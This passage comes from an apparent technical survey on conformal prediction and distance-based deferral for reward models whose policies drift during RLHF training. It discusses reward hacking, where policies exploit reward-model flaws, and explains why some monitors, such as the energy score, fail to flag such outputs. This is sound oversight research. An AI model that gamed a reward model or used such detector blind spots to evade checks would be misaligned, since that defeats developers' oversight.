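When the distance exceeds 0.9, the total variation bound on coverage is negative and gives no information, so the actual coverage could still be high. If the calibration and test outputs barely overlap, the calibration labels are consistent both with a reward model that is right about the new outputs and with one that is wrong about all of them.

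Policy training can easily reach that point. In the training run mentioned earlier, 94% of the policy's outputs began with the same line. If 1% of the calibration responses began with it, the distance would be at least 0.93.

Even harmless changes in wording can add up to a large total variation distance over a long text. For example, two policies might write the same 500-word responses except for a choice between two synonyms at every word. If the old policy picks the first synonym 50% of the time and the new policy picks it 55% of the time, the total variation distance between them is about 0.74. That leaves a coverage guarantee of only 16%, although the choice of synonyms may not affect the reward model's errors.

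Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) point out in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* that the distance between errors can be much smaller than the distance between high-dimensional examples. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) likewise derives bounds from Kolmogorov–Smirnov distances, which are often much smaller than total variation distances. But a developer needs labels for the new outputs to know the errors on them, and a developer who had those labels could simply recalibrate. For classification, Correia and Louizos avoid needing these labels by considering every label that each new output could have, but they acknowledge that the resulting bounds may be loose.

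Barber and colleagues also prove a bound that allows the new output to depend on the calibration set, as it does if the policy trained on the intervals. For each calibration example, we imagine swapping it with the test example and ask how much the distribution of the whole dataset changes. The loss of coverage is at most

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_{TV}(Z, Z^{i}),$$

where *n* is now the number of calibration examples, *Z* is the full sequence of examples and $Z^i$ is the sequence after swapping example *i* with the test example. It is zero for exchangeable data. For a heavily optimised policy it is as uninformative as the simpler bound, since a swapped output would be easy to spot among the calibration responses.

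### Coverage measured during training

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured a preference reward model's conformal coverage on the outputs of a policy optimised against it. The nearest result concerns questions with checkable answers. *C-GRPO* (Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) used conformal prediction to decide how many answers a policy should sample per question during reinforcement learning. Its prediction set contains the answers the policy gives most often, and sampling stops when only one answer is left in the set. For code, it uses the position of the first program that passes all the tests.

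The policy changes throughout training, so Fayyazi and colleagues recalibrated every 50 steps, sampling new answers to 200 calibration questions from the current policy. At step 300, coverage on held-out questions was within 0.9 percentage points of the target on all six benchmarks. The targets ranged from 44% to 90%, because a set of sampled answers cannot contain a correct answer that the policy never generates.

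These figures support recalibration, but they are suspiciously good. With 200 calibration questions and at most 400 test questions, chance alone should typically move measured coverage by about 3 points. Two of the benchmarks, HumanEval and GPQA-Diamond, have only 164 and 198 questions in total, too few for the calibration and test sets the paper describes.

Fayyazi and colleagues also trained and calibrated a policy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested it on other subjects without recalibrating. The target was 88%.

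| Test questions | Estimated total variation distance | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.00 | 87.9% |
| Algebra | 0.06 | 83.6% |
| MATH-500, mixed competition problems | 0.15 | 76.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science | 0.29 | 70.4% |

They report that coverage stayed above the total variation bound in every row. But they estimated the distances from a few summary features, such as the share of questions solved and the variation in response length. Graduate-level science questions are easy to tell from school word problems, so the true distance in the last row must be close to 1, where the bound guarantees nothing. The drop from 88% to 70% is more informative than the comparison with the bound.

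Recalibration takes little work in this setting because an answer key can label any number of new answers. For open-ended responses, people would need to rate 200 new ones for each of the six calibrations, and the policy would keep changing while they worked. Fayyazi and colleagues leave the extension to preference-model scores for future work.

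## Can weighting or online updating restore coverage after a shift?

Recalibrating on new human ratings after every policy change restores coverage, but it is slow and expensive. A cheaper option is to keep the old calibration set and weight its examples so that the set resembles the new responses. Another is online updating, which widens or narrows the intervals as labels for recent outputs arrive.

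### Weighting the calibration examples

If a kind of response is three times as common under the new policy, each calibration example of that kind should count three times. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, turned this idea into a method with a guarantee:

1. For each calibration response $X_i$, compute the likelihood ratio $w(X_i)$, which is how many times likelier the response is under the new distribution than under the old one. Do the same for the new response *X*.
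2. Divide each ratio by the total, so that the weights add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{w(X_i)}{\sum_j w(X_j) + w(X)}, \qquad p_{\text{new}} = \frac{w(X)}{\sum_j w(X_j) + w(X)}$$

3. Sort the calibration errors and add up their weights, starting from the smallest error, until the sum reaches 1 − α. The error at that point is the threshold *q*.
4. If all the calibration weights together fall short of 1 − α, set *q* to infinity and return every possible rating.

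The new response needs its own weight because its error is unknown and could be the largest. When all the ratios are equal, every weight is 1/(*n* + 1) and the method reduces to ordinary conformal prediction.

In the earlier example, the 19 calibration errors gave a threshold of 0.75. Suppose the three responses with the largest errors (0.68, 0.75 and 1.40) are three times as likely under the new policy, and all other calibration responses have a ratio of 1. If the new response also has a ratio of 1, the ratios sum to 16 + 9 + 1 = 26, and 90% of that is 23.4. Adding the ratios in order from the smallest error gives 22 at 0.75 and 25 at 1.40, so the threshold rises to 1.40. If the new response has a ratio of 3, the total is 28, and 90% of that is 25.2. The calibration ratios sum to only 25, so the interval is unbounded.

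Coverage is still guaranteed to be at least 1 − α at any sample size, but under different conditions. The calibration examples must be independent draws from the old distribution, and the new example must be an independent draw from the new one. This rules out a policy trained on the calibration labels, a case called feedback covariate shift. Labels for a given response must not have changed, and the new policy must not produce any response that had zero probability under the old one. The developer must also know the ratios, at least up to a constant factor, which cancels in step 2.

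Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, using 5,000 random splits and a coverage target of 90%. Ordinary conformal prediction had 90.2% coverage without a shift and 82.2% after they shifted the test set. Weighting with the true likelihood ratios raised coverage on the shifted set to 90.8%, although it varied more from split to split.

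### Likelihood ratios from language models

In most applications nobody knows the likelihood ratios. Language models are a fortunate exception, because a developer can compute the probability of any response by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. If the prompts come from the same distribution as before, the ratio is

$$w(x,y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}.$$

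The ratio is also simple for best-of-n sampling. If *F* is the share of the policy's responses to a prompt that score below a given response, that response is $nF^{\,n-1}$ times as likely among best-of-n winners as among random responses. The developer can estimate *F* without human ratings by sampling more responses and scoring them with the reward model.

This advantage disappears when responses come from people, or from another company's model whose probabilities are unavailable. It also disappears when users start asking different questions, since nobody knows the probability of a prompt. Many systems also drop unlikely tokens before sampling, so a response from the new policy may have had zero probability under the old settings, in which case no weight can correct for it.

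### What weighting costs

Suppose a developer has 1,000 calibration responses with a total weight near 1,000, which is its expected value. At α = 0.1, the interval is unbounded when the new response has more than a tenth of the combined weight:

$$\frac{w}{1000 + w} > 0.1 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad w > 111.$$

A small change per token can make a response 111 times more likely under the new policy. The response's log-probability has to rise by ln 111, or about 4.7 nats (units of natural logarithm). For a 300-token response, that is about 0.016 nats per token, so each token becomes about 1.6% more likely on average. Ten times as many calibration responses would raise the limit only from 4.7 to 7.0 nats.

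Long before the intervals become unbounded, a few heavily weighted examples start to determine the threshold. Tibshirani and colleagues use a common rule of thumb for the effective sample size:

$$\hat n = \frac{\left(\sum_i w(X_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(X_i)^2}$$

The table applies the rule to shifts from the previous examples, replacing the sums with their expected values. The last column assumes a total weight of exactly 1,000.

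| Shift | Effective size of 1,000 calibration examples | New responses with an unbounded interval |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 4 | 438 | 0% |
| Best of 16 | 121 | 0% |
| Best of 256 | 8 | 57% |
| Normal example, optimisation strength λ = 1 | 135 | 0.4% |
| Normal example, λ = 1.5 | 11 | 12% |
| 500 words, first of two synonyms chosen 55% of the time instead of 50% | 7 | 17% |

Weighting looks practical for best-of-n sampling when n is moderate. A developer with 1,000 old ratings of random responses can get valid intervals for the best of 16 responses without collecting new ratings.

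The synonyms in the last row are more worrying. Because the ratio depends on the whole text, a harmless change in word choice leaves very little effective calibration data. Training a real policy changes many such word choices.

The developer could instead compute the ratio for a summary of the response, such as its score. Harmless changes in wording would then have little effect on the ratio. But the coverage guarantee would require responses with the same score to have the same distribution of errors under both policies. This condition fails if high scores came from good answers under the old policy but come from exploiting flaws in the reward model under the new one.

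### When nobody knows the ratios

Without the policies' probabilities, a developer can estimate the ratios by training a classifier to tell old outputs from new ones. If the training data has equal numbers of each, an output that the classifier gives an 80% probability of being new has an estimated ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4. This needs no labels for the new outputs, but the finite-sample guarantee no longer holds, and two papers from 2022 prove that no better method can restore it.

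Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022), in *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift*, consider a developer who has labelled examples from the old distribution and only unlabelled ones from the new. The developer knows that labels for a given input have not changed, but nothing else about the shift. Inputs and labels are continuous, with a joint density. Suppose a procedure has coverage of at least 1 − α on the new distribution in every such situation. Then, in every such situation and for almost every label *y*,

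$$P\big(y \in C(X)\big) \ge 1-\alpha,$$

where *X* is a new input. As in the impossibility result for conditional coverage, almost every label is in the set at least 90% of the time. Yang, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022), in *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift*, add that if labels can be any real number, the expected length of the set is infinite.

Both proofs use Shah and Peters' theorem that no test can usefully detect whether labels depend on the source of the data once the inputs are taken into account. Continuous inputs never repeat exactly, so labels may depend on some detail too fine for the sample to reveal, and that detail may differ between old and new inputs. Assuming that the distribution of labels given inputs has not changed therefore rules out almost nothing, and a procedure that is valid whenever this assumption holds must also be valid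 when the new labels are arbitrary.

Text and ratings differ from this setting in three ways:

- *Ratings are bounded.* The infinite length does not carry over, but the average length is again at least 3.6 points on a scale from 1 to 5.
- *The winner of a pair is discrete.* Qiu and colleagues note that a similar result holds for discrete labels. If A and B are each in the set at least 90% of the time, the set is {A, B} at least 80% of the time.
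- *Text is discrete as well.* Short responses can recur in both sources, which gives a developer something to compare. For long ones the result should hold approximately, as the one for conditional coverage does.

As Qiu and colleagues point out, the argument fails if the developer knows the likelihood ratios, which someone with access to both policies can compute. The argument also assumes that the procedure never abstains from returning a set.

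Asymptotic coverage guarantees are still possible. Yang and colleagues combine an estimate of the likelihood ratio with an estimate of how nonconformity scores depend on the input. The coverage error is at most about the product of the two estimation errors, so it vanishes if either estimate is accurate enough. Both estimates may be poor for a heavily optimised policy. A classifier can tell the policy's outputs from old ones almost perfectly, so the estimated ratios become extremely large. The second estimate requires predicting the reward model's errors on unfamiliar responses, which is the original problem.

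Qiu and colleagues tested their large-sample method on predictions of HIV risk in South Africa, where the shift was from urban and rural communities to communities on the edges of cities. Ordinary conformal prediction had 93.0% coverage and their method had 94.1%, against a target of 95%. They suggest that the shortfall may be due to a slight difference between the populations in the distribution of labels given inputs.

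### Several rounds of training

Calibration examples may come from several policies, each trained on data that earlier ones produced. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, proved that suitable weights exist even then. If *f* is the joint density of the whole sequence of examples, the weight of example *i* is

$$p_i = \frac{\sum_{\sigma:\,\sigma(n+1)=i} f(z_{\sigma(1)},\dots,z_{\sigma(n+1)})}{\sum_{\sigma} f(z_{\sigma(1)},\dots,z_{\sigma(n+1)})}.$$

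The denominator sums the density over every order of the *n* + 1 examples, and the numerator sums it over only the orders with example *i* last. The weight is therefore the probability that example *i* came last, given the examples but not their order. If the data are exchangeable, all orders are equally likely, so every weight is 1/(*n* + 1).

With one calibration response *a* and one new response *b*, there are only two orders. If the old policy wrote one response and an independent new policy the other, and labels given responses have not changed, the weight of *a* is

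$$\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(b)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(b) + \pi_{\text{old}}(b)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(a)} = \frac{w(a)}{w(a)+w(b)},$$

which is the weight that Tibshirani and colleagues use.

The theorem covers any distribution with a density, or the equivalent for discrete data, but the developer has to know that density and evaluate it for every ordering of the examples. Even with 19 calibration examples and one new one, there are 20! ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings. With 1,000 calibration examples, the number of orderings has more than 2,500 digits.

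Some assumptions make the sum smaller. If the distribution of labels given responses never changes, the label probabilities cancel and only the policies' probabilities remain. If the first 1,000 examples are independent draws from one policy, and five later rounds add one example each, the number of terms drops to about 10¹⁵. Prinster and colleagues then approximate the weights by considering only the last few rounds. Considering two rounds leaves about a million terms, but the guarantee no longer strictly applies.

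Prinster and colleagues tested the approximation on simulated protein design, starting with 32 training and 32 calibration examples and running ten rounds of optimisation. When they corrected for the last three or four rounds, average coverage over 500 runs stayed at or above the target in every round. It fell below the target with ordinary conformal prediction and with a correction for only one round. Some of the intervals were infinite, but limiting how aggressively the algorithm chose new proteins kept them finite without losing coverage. Prinster and colleagues also suggest that a prediction set containing every label could trigger deferral to an expert.

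### Limiting how far the policy moves

Limiting the shift is the main idea of *Conformal Policy Control*, the 2026 paper in which Prinster and colleagues warned against picking the most optimised policy that still looks safe. Their method starts from a safe policy whose risk is acceptable and an optimised policy whose risk is unknown. Risk here means the average of any bounded loss, for example 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other. The method limits the optimised policy to

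$$\pi^{(\beta)}(y \mid x) \propto \min\{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_{\text{safe}}(y \mid x)\}.$$

A small β gives back the safe policy, and a very large β leaves the optimised policy unchanged. To choose β, the developer does the following:

1. Collect responses from the safe policy and label their losses.
2. For a small β, estimate the risk of the limited policy by weighting these losses. Include the future response with the largest weight it could have and the worst possible loss.
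3. Increase β step by step, and stop at the last value before the estimate exceeds the tolerance α.

A developer could use the method to protect coverage by counting a miss by a frozen conformal interval as the loss. In the earlier example, the share of flattering responses rose from 5% to 50% and overall coverage fell to 66%. Flattering responses are 10 times as likely under the new policy, and other responses are about half as likely. Suppose the developer accepts 80% coverage. With β = 3, flattering responses keep 3 × 5 = 15 points of probability and the others keep all 50, so the flattering share is 15/65 = 23%. Coverage is 40% for flattering responses and 92.6% for the rest, so overall coverage is just over 80%.

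The developer can sample from the limited policy without retraining by drawing a response from the optimised policy and accepting it with probability min{1, βπ_safe/π_new}. In this example, the developer accepts 30% of flattering responses and all the others, or 65% of responses overall.

In practice the limit applies to each complete response, because a developer doesn't know in advance which kinds of response matter. With β = 3, the log-probability of the whole text can rise by only 1.1 nats (apart from a small correction for rescaling) before the method starts rejecting the response. Harmless changes of wording count towards that limit along with harmful ones.

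The guarantee is that the average loss is at most

$$\alpha + \max(\alpha,\, B-\alpha)\,\varepsilon,$$

where *B* is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much β changes, in relative terms, when one calibration example is replaced by another. For α = 0.2, *B* = 1 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 0.24. The theorem assumes that prompts keep the same distribution and that the developer knows the policies' probabilities. It also assumes the exact weights from the 2024 paper, which are too expensive to compute. The experiments treat all past policies as one mixture and estimate the largest weight from samples, so the guarantee does not strictly cover them.

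In the experiment closest to reward-model training, a small language model (14 million parameters) designed sequences of 32 symbols for an artificial objective that mimics protein design. Prinster and colleagues retrained the model with DPO after each round of feedback. Without a limit, the share of sequences that broke the rules of the task soon rose above 80%. The method kept that share under control, and at tolerances above 60% the optimisation worked slightly better than without a limit, probably because it wasted fewer attempts. But a tolerance of 60% would be far too loose for harmful responses.

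In a second experiment, an algorithm chose which examples to label next on three tabular datasets, with a 20% tolerance for examples that violated an artificial constraint. The method stayed within the tolerance and sometimes ended with more accurate predictions. A third experiment removed doubtful claims from GPT-3.5's answers to medical questions and kept the share of false claims within the tolerance at every level tested. That experiment adjusted only the filter, so it does not test limits on a policy.

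### From average risk to high probability

An individual policy can have high risk even when average risk is controlled. If the chosen policy has a risk of 5% four times out of five and 30% otherwise, the average risk is 10%, but a developer who trains only one policy has a one in five chance of getting a risk of 30%.

In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (November 2026), Guo, Prinster and colleagues aim to keep the probability that the risk exceeds α at or below δ. Their method changes both the weights and the choice of policy.

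The weights come from a table with one row per policy and one column per response, where each entry is the probability that the policy gives to the response. The Sinkhorn algorithm rescales the rows and columns in turn until each adds up to 1. The last row then approximates the weights for the new policy. This accounts for all past rounds without summing over every possible order of the responses.

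To choose a policy, they add a safety margin to each candidate's estimated risk:

1. Multiply each calibration example's contribution to the estimation error by a random draw from a standard normal distribution.
2. Add up the results for each candidate policy and record the largest sum.
3. Repeat this many times, and take the level that a share 1 − δ of the recorded values stay below as the margin.
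4. Choose only among candidates whose estimated risk plus the margin is at most α. If there are none, use the safe policy.

Using the largest sum over all candidates protects against picking one whose risk is underestimated by chance. But the guarantee is asymptotic, so it doesn't apply at any particular sample size. It also requires a fixed, finite set of candidates and a positive minimum probability for every action under every policy. These requirements are reasonable for choosing among a few treatments. When each action is a whole 300-token response, however, there are so many possible actions that the minimum must be tiny, and it could take an enormous sample for the asymptotics to become accurate.

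Guo and colleagues tested the method on three tasks:

| Task | Risk | α | δ | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer diagnosis | Missed cancers | 0.04 | 0.1 | 500 |
| Stock investment | Choosing the worst option | 0.1 | 0.1 | 500 |
| SafetyBench, questions about safety | Errors among answered questions | 0.1 | 0.2 | 200 |

The method met the high-probability target on all three and had the lowest risk of the methods compared, as expected given its extra margin. On breast cancer, a version without the margin kept average risk below 4% from the start with only 50 initial examples, while the alternatives needed more data.

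SafetyBench is the only one of the three that uses a language model. For that experiment, Guo and colleagues used a fixed sequence of fine-tuned checkpoints that did not depend on the calibration data, and controlled the risk by letting the model decline to answer. The losses in all these experiments come from known outcomes, which open-ended responses lack.

### Updating the intervals as labels arrive

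Weighting tries to correct the intervals before any new labels exist. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, correct them afterwards. Their method keeps a working error rate $\alpha_t$, builds each interval for coverage of 1 − $\alpha_t$, and changes $\alpha_t$ when the label arrives:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the interval missed the label and 0 otherwise. With a target error rate of α = 0.1 and the step size γ = 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès use, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. These changes cancel out when there are nine hits for every miss.

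The guarantee needs no assumptions about the data. If $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the method returns every possible label, which cannot miss, so $\alpha_t$ rises again. If it exceeds 1, the method returns the empty set, which always misses. Therefore $\alpha_t$ stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up all the updates gives

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max\{\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1\}+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

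If $\alpha_1$ is 0.1, the right-hand side is 181/*T*. After 1,000 labelled outputs, the average miss rate can be 18 percentage points above the target, and guaranteeing that it is within one point takes about 18,100 labels. A larger γ tightens the bound but makes the interval widths fluctuate more.

Gibbs and Candès tried the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks. Coverage over windows of 500 trading days stayed close to the 90% target for every stock. With a fixed error rate, coverage drifted far from the target for some stocks, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

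Long-run coverage guarantees nothing about any single output. A procedure that ignores the response and repeatedly returns the whole rating scale nine times and then the empty set once has exactly 90% coverage. Adaptive conformal inference can end up close to this. If a policy learns to write responses on which the reward model's errors are larger than any error in a fixed calibration set, every bounded interval misses. Once $\alpha_t$ is near zero, one miss pushes it below zero, nine unbounded intervals bring it back, and the next bounded interval misses again. This cycle has 90% coverage, but none of its intervals give the developer useful information.

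Another version avoids this problem by updating the threshold *q* itself, which can grow past the largest calibration error. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, studied the drawbacks of such updates when there is no shift. Suppose errors lie between 0 and 4, and *q* rises by 0.045 after a miss and falls by 0.005 after a hit. The number of misses then always stays within 81 of its target, which is 10% of outputs. But an ideal interval with exactly 90% coverage would average 100,000 misses in a million independent outputs, with a standard deviation of 300. The update therefore has to keep correcting for chance by widening intervals that were already right.

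Gui and colleagues found where this tradeoff begins. If the allowed gap between actual and target coverage shrinks no faster than 1/√*T*, a method can stay within that limit on any sequence and, when there is no shift, still approach exact coverage as fast as ordinary conformal prediction. Any tighter limit slows that approach. Their method achieves the best possible rate by using ordinary conformal prediction and overriding it only when the gap is about to exceed the limit.

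Shrinking the step size over time also stabilizes the intervals, but it makes them slow to respond to a late shift, so it is a poor choice when the policy is still training. The method in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) instead adapts to the size of the shift and bounds the error over shorter periods. Its bound on coverage at a given time requires a smoothness assumption.

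In a 2024 experiment by Prinster and colleagues, an algorithm chose 70 examples to label, one after another. Adaptive conformal inference lost coverage, while the weighted method did not. The adaptive method's long-run guarantee could not have helped much, since at γ = 0.005 the bound does not limit the miscoverage rate over the first 200 outputs.

Labels are the main obstacle for a reward model, because if people rated every output, nobody would need the model's score. A developer could have people rate a random 1% of outputs and update the intervals only on those. Because the choice is random, the unrated outputs would have about the same long-run coverage as the rated ones. But collecting 18,100 ratings would take about 1.8 million outputs, and the policy might change many times during that period.

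## How do distance-based deferral rules work, and how well do they pick out errors?

A distance-based deferral rule doesn't need both policies' probabilities, as weighting does, or a steady supply of labels, as online updating does. The developer runs the reward model on the prompt and response and records the list of numbers that one of its inner layers produces. This list, *z*, is the model's internal representation of the output. The rule defers the output if *z* is too far from the representations of the training examples.

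*AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a safety filter for software built on language models, is a typical case. It averages the token representations from the second-to-last layer and flags inputs whose distance exceeds a fixed threshold.

Swapping synonyms throughout a long response can change its probability enormously, which is a problem for likelihood ratios, but it should barely change a good representation of the response.

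### Three measures of distance

Nearest-neighbour distance is the simplest measure. If $z_{(k)}$ is the *k*-th closest training example to *z*, then

$$d_{\text{NN}}(z) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert.$$

With *k* = 1, a single odd training example can make a strange output look familiar, so developers often choose a larger *k*.

Mahalanobis distance replaces the individual examples with their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ:

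$$d_{\text{M}}(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}$$

In one dimension, this is the number of standard deviations from the mean. In several dimensions, a deviation counts for more in directions where the training examples vary little.

These two measures can disagree completely. Suppose the representation has only two numbers, and the training examples form two clusters. One cluster is (3, 0), (5, 0), (4, 1) and (4, −1), and the other is its mirror image, centered at (−4, 0). The mean of all eight points is (0, 0), and their variance is 16.5 horizontally and 0.5 vertically.

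| New output | Distance to nearest neighbour | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| (4, 2) | 1 | 3.0 |

With a threshold of 2, each rule would defer the output that the other accepts. Mahalanobis distance treats the training data as one cluster, so it is zero at the centre even though no examples are nearby. It is large at (4, 2) because the examples vary little vertically.

Giving each cluster its own mean fixes this. *AdaptiveGuard* uses one mean for safe inputs and another for unsafe inputs, and takes the smaller of the two distances. In the example, the distances become 5.7 for (0, 0) and 2.8 for (4, 2), which agrees with the nearest-neighbour ranking. But this requires cluster labels, which preference data usually lack. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) also tried a neighbour-based score, the local outlier factor, which compares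 how crowded the area around a point is with how crowded the areas around its neighbours are.

The third measure is the variance of a spectral-normalized Gaussian process (SNGP), which Xu and colleagues use in their reward model. An SNGP replaces the last layer of a neural network. It first turns the representation *z* into *D* random features,

$$\phi(z) = \sqrt{2/D}\,\cos(Wz + b),$$

where *W* and *b* are random numbers that stay fixed during training. The product of two outputs' features is approximately $\exp(-\lVert z - z' \rVert^2/2)$, which is 1 for identical representations and close to 0 for distant ones. After training, one more pass over the data gives the variance:

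$$v(z) = \phi(z)^\top \Big(\tau I + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi_i\phi_i^\top\Big)^{-1} \phi(z)$$

Here $p_i$ is the predicted probability for training example *i*, and τ is a small constant. Each training example near *z* lowers the variance, so an output far from all training examples keeps nearly the maximum variance. Examples with confident predictions lower the variance less, because $p_i(1-p_i)$ is 0.25 at a probability of 50% but about 0.05 at 95%.

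In the two-dimensional example, the similarity to the nearest training point is exp(−9/2) ≈ 0.01 for (0, 0) and exp(−1/2) ≈ 0.61 for (4, 2). The SNGP therefore ranks the outputs in the same order as nearest-neighbour distance does.

Spectral normalization limits how much a layer can stretch the distances between its inputs, which helps distances between representations reflect differences between texts. Xu and colleagues apply it only near the end of the network, so earlier layers can still distort distances.

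### Why a distant output might have a wrong score

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, give an argument that links Mahalanobis distance to error. Suppose the true reward is a linear function of the representation, θ·*z*, and representations average zero. Training produces an estimate $\hat\theta$, and suppose its error satisfies $(\hat\theta-\theta)^\top \Sigma\, (\hat\theta-\theta) \le B$ for some constant *B*. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

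$$\lvert \hat\theta \cdot z - \theta \cdot z \rvert \;\le\; \sqrt{B}\,\sqrt{z^\top \Sigma^{-1} z}.$$

The second factor on the right is the Mahalanobis distance, so at twice the distance, the score can be wrong by twice as much.

This is only an upper limit, so a distant output may still have an accurate score. The argument also assumes that the representation contains everything that affects the true reward. If the representation leaves out whether a claim is true, for example, a false response can be very close to the training data and still have a badly wrong score.

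### Lost in thousands of dimensions

Large language models have representations with thousands of dimensions, most of which may have nothing to do with what makes an output unfamiliar. The squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum over uncorrelated directions,

$$d_{\text{M}}^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{D} \frac{l_j^2}{\lambda_j},$$

where $l_j$ is the deviation from the mean in direction *j* and $\lambda_j$ is the variance there. For a familiar output, each term averages 1. With 4,096 dimensions and normally distributed data, the sum averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 91. An output that is three standard deviations out in five directions adds only about 45 to the sum. It would have a larger distance than a random familiar output just 64% of the time.

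That probability is called the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). A useless detector has an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect one has 100%.

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found this problem in an image classifier. Unfamiliar photographs stood out in the 120 directions with the largest variance but looked normal in the others, and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 75%. They proposed relative Mahalanobis distance, which is the squared distance from a class's mean minus the squared distance from the mean of all the data. Directions that don't distinguish the classes roughly cancel out, and the AUROC rose to 81%.

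The gain was larger for requests to a virtual assistant. With a language model that had not been fine-tuned on such requests, relative distance raised the AUROC from 75% to 92%. After fine-tuning, both distances reached about 98%, so the model's training can matter more than the choice of distance.

But more training does not always help. Ren and colleagues found that as a classifier of genetic sequences trained longer, its test accuracy rose from 82% to 86% while the AUROC of ordinary Mahalanobis distance fell from 66% to 53%. A developer who picks the most accurate reward-model checkpoint could therefore get one whose distances are nearly useless.

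### Early detectors for language models

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic used distance-based detection to try to reject harmful requests to an assistant without first collecting examples of them. They fitted a mean and covariance to a language model's representations of ordinary requests for help, then measured how far other requests were from that distribution.

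Their data had no natural classes, so they simplified the relative distance to

$$(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu) - (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma_{\text{diag}}^{-1} (z-\mu),$$

where $\Sigma_{\text{diag}}$ keeps the variances and sets all correlations to zero. This picks out unusual combinations of values. Suppose two features have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. A request at (1, 1), where both are high together, scores −0.9. A request at (1, −1) scores 18, even though each of its values is equally ordinary on its own.

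The best AUROC was about 0.85, from the middle layers of a model with 52 billion parameters. Giving the detector ten examples of harmful requests raised this to 0.94. With ten examples, even a model with 13 million parameters reached 0.86, so a few examples improved detection more than a 4,000-fold increase in model size.

Bai and colleagues tested whether distance separates harmful requests from helpful ones, not whether it finds a reward model's errors. *Trust The Typical* (2026) continues this line of work by modeling safe text and flagging prompts and outputs that fall outside it.

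LeVine and colleagues aimed at reward models directly, using the English summaries and machine translations described earlier. They avoided distances to training data because companies often do not release the data. Their detector needs only the two rewards for a pair:

$$E = -\ln\left(e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}\right)$$

This "energy score" comes from image classification, where a high output for a class suggests that the input resembles that class's training examples. Low rewards for both responses therefore count as a sign that the input is unfamiliar.

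The detector was weak. Its AUROC was 73% when only the responses were translated, 63% when only the prompts were, and 77% when both were. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the English pairs, it also accepted 71% of the pairs with translated responses.

The energy score also transfers poorly to reward models in principle. Rewards of 1.2 and 0.2 give an energy of −1.5. Adding 100 to both rewards changes the energy to −101.5 but leaves the implied preference the same. Worse, a policy that exploits the reward model gets high rewards, so its outputs have low energy and look in-distribution. Deferring high-energy outputs would therefore keep the ones most likely to be reward hacking.

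### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

Xu and colleagues measured what a developer cares about more, the accuracy of the final verdicts. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 6,766 preference pairs from HelpSteer2. It takes a prompt and both responses as a single input and predicts the difference in reward. The SNGP variance therefore measures how far a whole pair is from the training pairs. They convert it to an uncertainty

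$$u = \sqrt{1 + 10\,v(z)}$$

and send pairs with *u* above a threshold to DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons at length before it gives a verdict. For the other pairs, the reward model divides its predicted difference by *u*. This moves the predicted probability towards one half without changing the winner. The SNGP layer itself cost less than one percentage point of accuracy.

Sending pairs to a better judge tends to raise accuracy even when the pairs are chosen at random, so the fair baseline for a deferral rule is sending the same number of pairs at random. Xu and colleagues made this comparison on RewardBench (2,985 pairs) and RM-Bench (11,943 pairs), the second of which is designed to test whether a reward model confuses style with substance.

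| Threshold for *u* | RewardBench pairs sent | Accuracy, by uncertainty | Accuracy, at random | RM-Bench pairs sent | Accuracy, by uncertainty | Accuracy, at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No routing | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 1.45 | 1.9% | 88.0% | 87.2% | 2.0% | 68.7% | 68.5% |
| 1.40 | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 1.35 | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
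| 1.30 | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| Judge alone | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

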